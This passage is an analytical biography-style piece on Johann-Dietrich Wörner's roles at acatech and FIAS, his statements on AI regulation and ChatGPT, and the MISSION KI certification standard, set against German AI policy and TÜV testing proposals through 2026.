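The research ministry appoints every member of the platform's steering committee, although the platform calls itself an independent broker. When Wörner became co-chair, the committee had 14 members. Seven came from companies: SAP, Bosch, Continental, Infineon, the prosthetics maker Ottobock, and the software firms RapidMiner and Vistex. Four came from universities and research organisations. The other three were the minister, Wörner and Frank Riemensperger, also of acatech. Trade unions had members in the working groups but no seat on the committee.

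Some committee members also changed which organisation they represented. acatech's *Lernende Systeme* lists an earlier committee on which Ploss represented Infineon and Riemensperger the consulting firm Accenture. Both later represented acatech. When acatech appointed Riemensperger to its board, it noted that he had contributed to the acatech working groups from which the platform grew.

acatech has rules for this situation. acatech's *Guidelines for Advising Policymakers and the Public* commit it to advice that is science-based, independent, non-party-political and in the public interest. The German version, which acatech (2018) filed in parliament's lobby register, adds truthfulness and transparency, and applies codes of conduct from public relations and political consulting to its contacts with politicians. acatech's *Transparency* follows a ten-point disclosure scheme that Transparency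 International launched. For project work, acatech's *QM Handbuch* (2026) sets out who is responsible for each step and how acatech checks its publications. The handbook acknowledges that taking public and private money brings a high degree of responsibility.

These rules govern how acatech works and what it discloses, but the ministry decides who sits on the steering committee. The committee's many company members are well placed to judge what industry can use, though their companies also have a stake in how much the state spends on AI and how strictly it regulates the technology.

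### Eckert, Bär and the Hightech Agenda

Claudia Eckert succeeded Wörner as acatech's science president and as co-chair of the platform on 1 July 2025. Her background is closer to AI than his. She researches IT security, directs a Fraunhofer institute in that field and had belonged to the platform's working group on security, law and ethics since 2017. She co-chairs the platform with Dorothee Bär, who became research minister in May 2025.

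Bär's main programme is the Hightech Agenda, which makes AI one of six key technologies. In her foreword to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI verantwortlich gestalten*, she set a target for 10% of Germany's economic output to be AI-based ("KI-basiert") by 2030.

How ambitious the 10% target is depends on what counts as AI-based. For example, a car plant might add €100 million of value a year, of which €2 million comes from using AI to inspect welds. Counting the whole plant would contribute fifty times as much to the target as counting only the gain from AI. If whole plants count, a country could reach 10% by spreading simple AI tools thinly across large companies. Plattform Lernende Systeme reported that the members of the steering committee asked for clear, measurable targets at their 16th meeting.

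By their next meeting, on 22 June 2026, the government had a roadmap with 25 milestones and 27 packages of measures, including a very large AI computing centre, or "gigafactory". Plattform Lernende Systeme (2026) records that Eckert warned the government to consider early how the measures depend on one another. Susanne Boll, who heads the group on business models, told the committee that Germany still trailed its competitors in private AI investment and new AI companies. The monitoring had found a similar weakness in start-ups in 2022.

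The two meetings also treated more capable AI differently. At the first, members agreed that speculation about superintelligence should not distract from real technical developments. At the second, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi of TU Darmstadt told them that AI agents could automate cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale, and members then discussed how to address such risks more clearly.

### Director of FIAS

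FIAS's foundation board appointed Wörner, then 70, on 4 June 2025. He succeeded Eckhard Elsen, whose three-year term had ended in April. The institute builds mathematical and computer models, chiefly in physics, the life sciences and computer science, and AI is one of its research areas. Under Elsen it had made a common theme of "digital twins", computer models of a particular object or person, such as a patient, on which researchers can test an intervention before using it. Wörner told Goethe University Frankfurt that he wanted to link the institute's basic research with partners in science and industry in an "innovation chain". He had brought much the same aim to acatech in 2021.

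On 11 March 2026 he gave a keynote lecture there, "Dataspaces in Science and Technology". FIAS announced it as part of a workshop of PUNCH4NFDI, a group of physicists who study particles, nuclei and the universe and are developing common ways to manage research data. In a data space, organisations exchange data under agreed rules and technical standards, but each keeps control of its own data instead of handing it to a central database. The subject also connects his new post with his previous one. In 2020, under Streibich, the platform's steering committee had called for open European data spaces because AI was of little help where suitable training data were missing.

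## What Wörner has said about AI and its regulation

The main sources for Wörner's views on AI are a foreword and two events. He signed the foreword to the platform's 2022 progress report, opened an evening on ChatGPT in Munich in March 2023, and spoke at a conference in Tutzing, Bavaria, in January 2024. Only the foreword is in his own words. acatech largely paraphrased what he said at the two events, so the wording may be the academy's.

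### The 2022 foreword

Wörner's foreword follows one by Stark-Watzinger, who called for technological sovereignty and a faster route from research into practice. Wörner wrote that present methods would hardly cope with the climate crisis, population growth and people's wish for a good life, and that AI could help in medicine, transport, energy and recycling. His highest aim was for digital technology to serve people and respect their values.

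In Plattform Lernende Systeme's report, Wörner argued that, as with many technologies of the future, it is "in principle impossible" to define all the boundary conditions for AI in advance. He therefore wanted regulation to avoid unnecessary barriers and leave room for innovation, so that people can learn together where AI creates value and where they should set limits.

*Randbedingungen* ("boundary conditions") is an everyday word in German and also a structural engineering term for how something is held at its edges. Under an even load, a beam that rests on its supports sags five times as much as the same beam with both ends clamped, so engineers cannot calculate the sag without knowing how the beam is supported. Read this way, Wörner's point is that lawmakers have to write rules for AI before they know what will constrain it.

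Wörner is right that lawmakers can't know everything, but their ignorance alone doesn't favour light rules, because they can't foresee harmful applications any better than useful ones. No one defends "unnecessary" barriers, but people disagree about which ones are necessary, and the foreword gives no way to tell.

Learning by use also has a cost, which a small calculation illustrates. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of the other times. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, one needs enough clean uses to push that chance down to 5%, which gives roughly

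n ≈ 3/p

Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 uses without a failure. Testing a route planner this way does little harm, because a failure delays someone by only a few minutes. Testing a system that could black out a region is dangerous, because if it does fail once in 1,000 uses, the trial would cause three blackouts on average. People also can't learn from some harms until somebody looks for them, because they involve no visible accident. One example is a recruitment program that rejects slightly too many women.

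Wörner knew this problem from engineering. In his 2015 talk on nuclear waste, he wanted to cap the largest possible damage, however unlikely the accident. The foreword contains no such cap for AI, but three sentences are too few to conclude that he had dropped the idea.

*Design of a Quality Management System based on the EU Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the four risk classes in the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. The Act bans some practices outright and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, while low-risk systems such as spam filters have none.

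According to *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an analysis of the draft law, providers of high-risk systems must set up quality management, write technical documentation, pass a conformity assessment and register the system in an EU database before selling it. After the sale they must keep collecting data on how the system performs, and any substantial change requires a new assessment. The Act also provides for something close to Wörner's room to learn. Land Hessen (2026), reporting on a pilot project, said that every member state must set up at least one "regulatory sandbox", where companies develop and test new systems under the authorities' supervision.

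This arrangement answers much of the objection to learning by use, but it depends on lawmakers classifying uses correctly in advance, which Wörner doubted they could do. He had a point, since the European Commission's original 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

### ChatGPT and the wrong president

On 14 March 2023 Wörner opened an event in acatech's Tuesday series by showing what ChatGPT had produced for him. According to acatech's *Generative AI and ChatGPT* (2023), ChatGPT had written a very convincing description of the academy and a poem that made the audience smile, but gave a wrong answer when asked who acatech's current president was. acatech concluded that the program had great potential but that people must question its results.

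Volker Tresp, a professor of machine learning at LMU Munich, explained how such errors arise. A language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it, so it gives the most probable answer even when that answer is false. It sometimes invents content or sources. ChatGPT's training data at the time ended in 2021.

That probably accounts for the mixed result. acatech's work had hardly changed in years, and many texts described it in similar terms. Its presidents do change, and Wörner took office in March 2021, so most of the text the model had learned from about the academy would have named other people. The question was also harder than it looks, since acatech normally has two presidents. acatech did not report which name ChatGPT gave, so this explanation remains a guess. The problem for users is that right and wrong answers look equally assured. Ute Schmid, also on the panel,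 added that ChatGPT, unlike a website, gives its text without context, which makes its credibility hard to judge.

In acatech's paraphrase, Wörner concluded that ChatGPT was a helpful tool for "rough" ideas and amusing creations, but for serious research he recommended verified sources "for now".

Some people in the audience of a panel that Wörner had opened objected to learning by use, asking why the public had received the technology before anyone had assessed its effects on them. acatech recorded no reply from Wörner, but it did record one from Schmid, who said that developing the right skills matters most.

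### The call for calm in Tutzing

In January 2024, acatech and a Bavarian academy for political education brought about 30 people to Tutzing for two days to discuss whether AI improves society. The report on the meeting, acatech's *The Ketchup has finally slid out onto the plate* (2024), takes its title from the journalist Richard Gutjahr, who compared AI's progress to a ketchup bottle that gives only drops for a while and then a plateful.

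Wörner asked for a calmer debate, "because this technology will not create a new reality either". He wanted people to discuss realistic scenarios, to avoid slowing AI's innovative power too much in advance. On a panel later that day, just after the mathematician Gitta Kutyniok had raised discrimination by AI as a risk, he said that the risks were undoubtedly real but manageable, for example if an independent body checked and certified AI applications.

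The argument about slowing innovation in advance is the same as in the foreword. Certification by an independent body is also a kind of barrier, but Wörner evidently considered it a necessary one. acatech's *Strengthening the resilience of our economy and society* (2020) records that the platform's steering committee had already concluded in May 2020, while he was still at ESA, that certified AI could become a competitive advantage over American and Chinese suppliers. Platform members including Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel also wrote a white paper on the subject, *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*.

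The sources consulted contain no statement by Wörner on whether the AI Act is a good law, on general AI, on humans losing control of AI systems, or on the open letters of 2023. One of those letters called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and another ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He may have spoken about these subjects elsewhere. The closest statement is in the foreword to acatech's *Jahresbericht 2023*, where he and two colleagues mention that the platform had examined the AI Act but pass no judgement on the law.

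### What certification involves

acatech's report on Tutzing pointed to the academy's own project, MISSION KI, as the place where suitable testing standards were under development. Its €32 million of federal money also covered work on data spaces, help for AI start-ups and two centres in Berlin and Kaiserslautern, so the standard itself cost less than that. acatech's *MISSION KI* (2023) names six partners for the testing work, including the consulting firm PwC, a Fraunhofer institute, the electrical engineering association VDE and TÜV AI.Lab, which belongs to Germany's technical inspection organisations. They planned to define a voluntary German quality label for AI.

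The project ended in December 2025. A month earlier the partners presented a voluntary standard for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold and an online portal for applying it, according to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025). The fullest description is OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in a catalogue of tools that the organisation does not itself vet. The standard covers six qualities:

| Quality | What an assessor looks at |
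|---|---|
| Reliability | performance, robustness, fallback plans |
| Cybersecurity | resistance to attacks specific to AI |
| Data | quality, access, protection of personal and company data |
| Non-discrimination | unjustified distortions, accessibility, involvement of those affected |
| Transparency | documentation, explainability, information for outsiders |
| Human oversight | people's ability to supervise the system and step in |

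A company first describes the system, its purpose and the setting in which it will run. It then works out how much protection each quality needs in that use, though it may never leave out reliability. In a program that distributes electricity, discrimination is hardly a concern, but transparency matters a great deal because operators and regulators must be able to see why the program sent power where it did.

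The assessor then breaks each quality down into criteria, each criterion into indicators and each indicator into things that can be observed, and grades these from A to D. A criterion with a high need for protection requires an A. If the electricity program gets a B on such a criterion for transparency, it fails, even if it gets top marks for cybersecurity.

A pass means that the company's measures look appropriate, but it does not quantify the remaining risk. In Wörner's formula, R = p × D, the company learns neither p, the probability of a failure, nor D, the size of the damage. The result applies only to the version tested and lapses if the purpose changes, outside conditions change, or someone substantially alters the system.

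In Tutzing, Wörner spoke of an independent body that checks and certifies, whereas the standard is a self-assessment in which outside validation is optional. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) offers assessments as a consulting service, with a kick-off workshop, continuous support and a report that VDE and the customer write together. That may well improve the product, but an adviser who helps prepare the evidence is poorly placed to act as an independent examiner.

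The standard also draws on a Fraunhofer testing catalogue. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that the catalogue cannot prove compliance with the AI Act on its own, because Fraunhofer finished it before the law was final. The paper also warns that certificates under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 do not show that a particular system meets the Act's requirements, because they cover how an organisation manages AI.

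It is hard to find anyone who uses the MISSION KI standard. The German Research Centre for AI (DFKI) tried out test methods for the project on five medical applications. DFKI's *TrustifAI* lists them, including detecting skin cancer in images, supporting decisions on tumour treatment and forecasting demand for ambulances. These were trials within the project, though, and DFKI particularly targeted high-risk applications, which the finished standard does not cover. The OECD's entry listed no use cases in January 2026, and VDE's February 2026 offer names no customers. Companies may be using the standard without publicising it, since the portal's software is free and a self-assessment needs no outside party.

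Independent certification in Wörner's sense was only beginning in late 2026. In September the TÜV organisations were testing a joint scheme with pilot partners and planned to open it to companies at the end of the year, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*. A day after that announcement, the Austrian research centre Know Center presented its own seal in Vienna. The first recipient was the prototype of an AI assistant for the Austrian association of cities and towns, according to the centre's *Erstes Gütesiegel für vertrauenswürdige KI vorgestellt* (2026).

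### Fixed purposes and general models

Certification works best for systems with a single task, such as detecting skin cancer. A tester can collect several thousand images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, run the program on them and count how many cancers it misses, separately for light and dark skin. Doctors know roughly how serious a missed cancer and a false alarm each are. The result is a failure rate for a known task, close to what a structural engineer would want before approving a new kind of concrete.

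Even then, a test can miss the main question of whether a system should be used. At Tutzing, the political scientist Christoph Bieber gave the example of AI that monitors parking spaces. Such a system might read every number plate correctly, but a town would still have to decide whether one of its first "smart city" projects should be a way of fining its citizens.

A general model has no single use to test, because its users decide what it does. The same model can draft a school essay and, an hour later, operate a company's accounts. Under the MISSION KI standard, a result lapses when the intended purpose changes, which happens with almost every user of a general model. A tester can still assess one application built on the model, such as a town hall's help desk, but a pass covers only that application.

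The TÜV organisations nevertheless think independent testing can extend to the most capable models. Their white paper, as summarised in November 2026 in *Frontier-KI* in the trade magazine manage it, calls for tests during development, before release and in operation, with sector specialists taking part where AI runs factories, vehicles or power supplies. TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* also calls for an internationally binding safety framework. The organisations would earn money from such tests. Their proposal is not law, but the AI Act already places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and further duties where a model poses systemic risk.

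Wörner's claim that certification makes the risks manageable is therefore plausible for an application with a fixed purpose, even though his own academy's scheme fell short of that. Whether it holds for general models is still an open question. In Tutzing he spoke of "AI applications", and on a narrow reading his claim covered only those. But the conference was about the upheaval ChatGPT had set off, and ChatGPT runs on a general model.

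### The debate in 2026

Wörner's remark about "a new reality" still holds if he meant that AI leaves people with the same laws, institutions and responsibilities as before, but it is harder to defend if he meant that AI would change no more than earlier technologies had. By November 2026, according to the magazine *manage it*, the TÜV proposal was raising the question of what proof of safety a company needs before it gives AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, access to its data, business processes or technical plant.

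This also makes his verdict on ChatGPT look dated. In March 2023 he recommended it for rough ideas and amusing creations. Johannes Hoffart of the software company SAP, who spoke in Munich the same evening, expected more of the technology. According to acatech, he thought humans would eventually write hardly any original code. Wörner's other advice, to rely on verified sources, has held up better. In September 2026 TÜV-Verband still saw a growing number of reports of AI systems giving wrong results.

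Many Germans remain worried about AI. A survey by the digital industry association Bitkom, *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), found that just under half of Germans fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and 92% want an emergency off switch for all AI systems. A majority still sees AI as more of an opportunity than a risk. TÜV-Verband found that 79% fear incalculable risks from AI, and that only 53% of those who use it trust its answers to be correct.

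These figures don't refute Wörner, because surveys measure people's fear rather than the danger. People can also be calm and still expect the worst, as earthquake engineers do when they calculate for the rare severe case instead of leaving it out as unrealistic. A calm debate therefore need not lead to lighter rules, although Wörner seemed to assume in Tutzing that it would.

His 2015 talk fits the Bitkom figures better than his remarks on AI do. In it, he argued that people accept more danger when they expect a benefit and feel in control. Most Germans expect a benefit from AI, and nearly all of them want an off switch to give them control. By that argument, an appeal for calm will achieve little by itself, and a working off switch or a credible independent test would achieve more.
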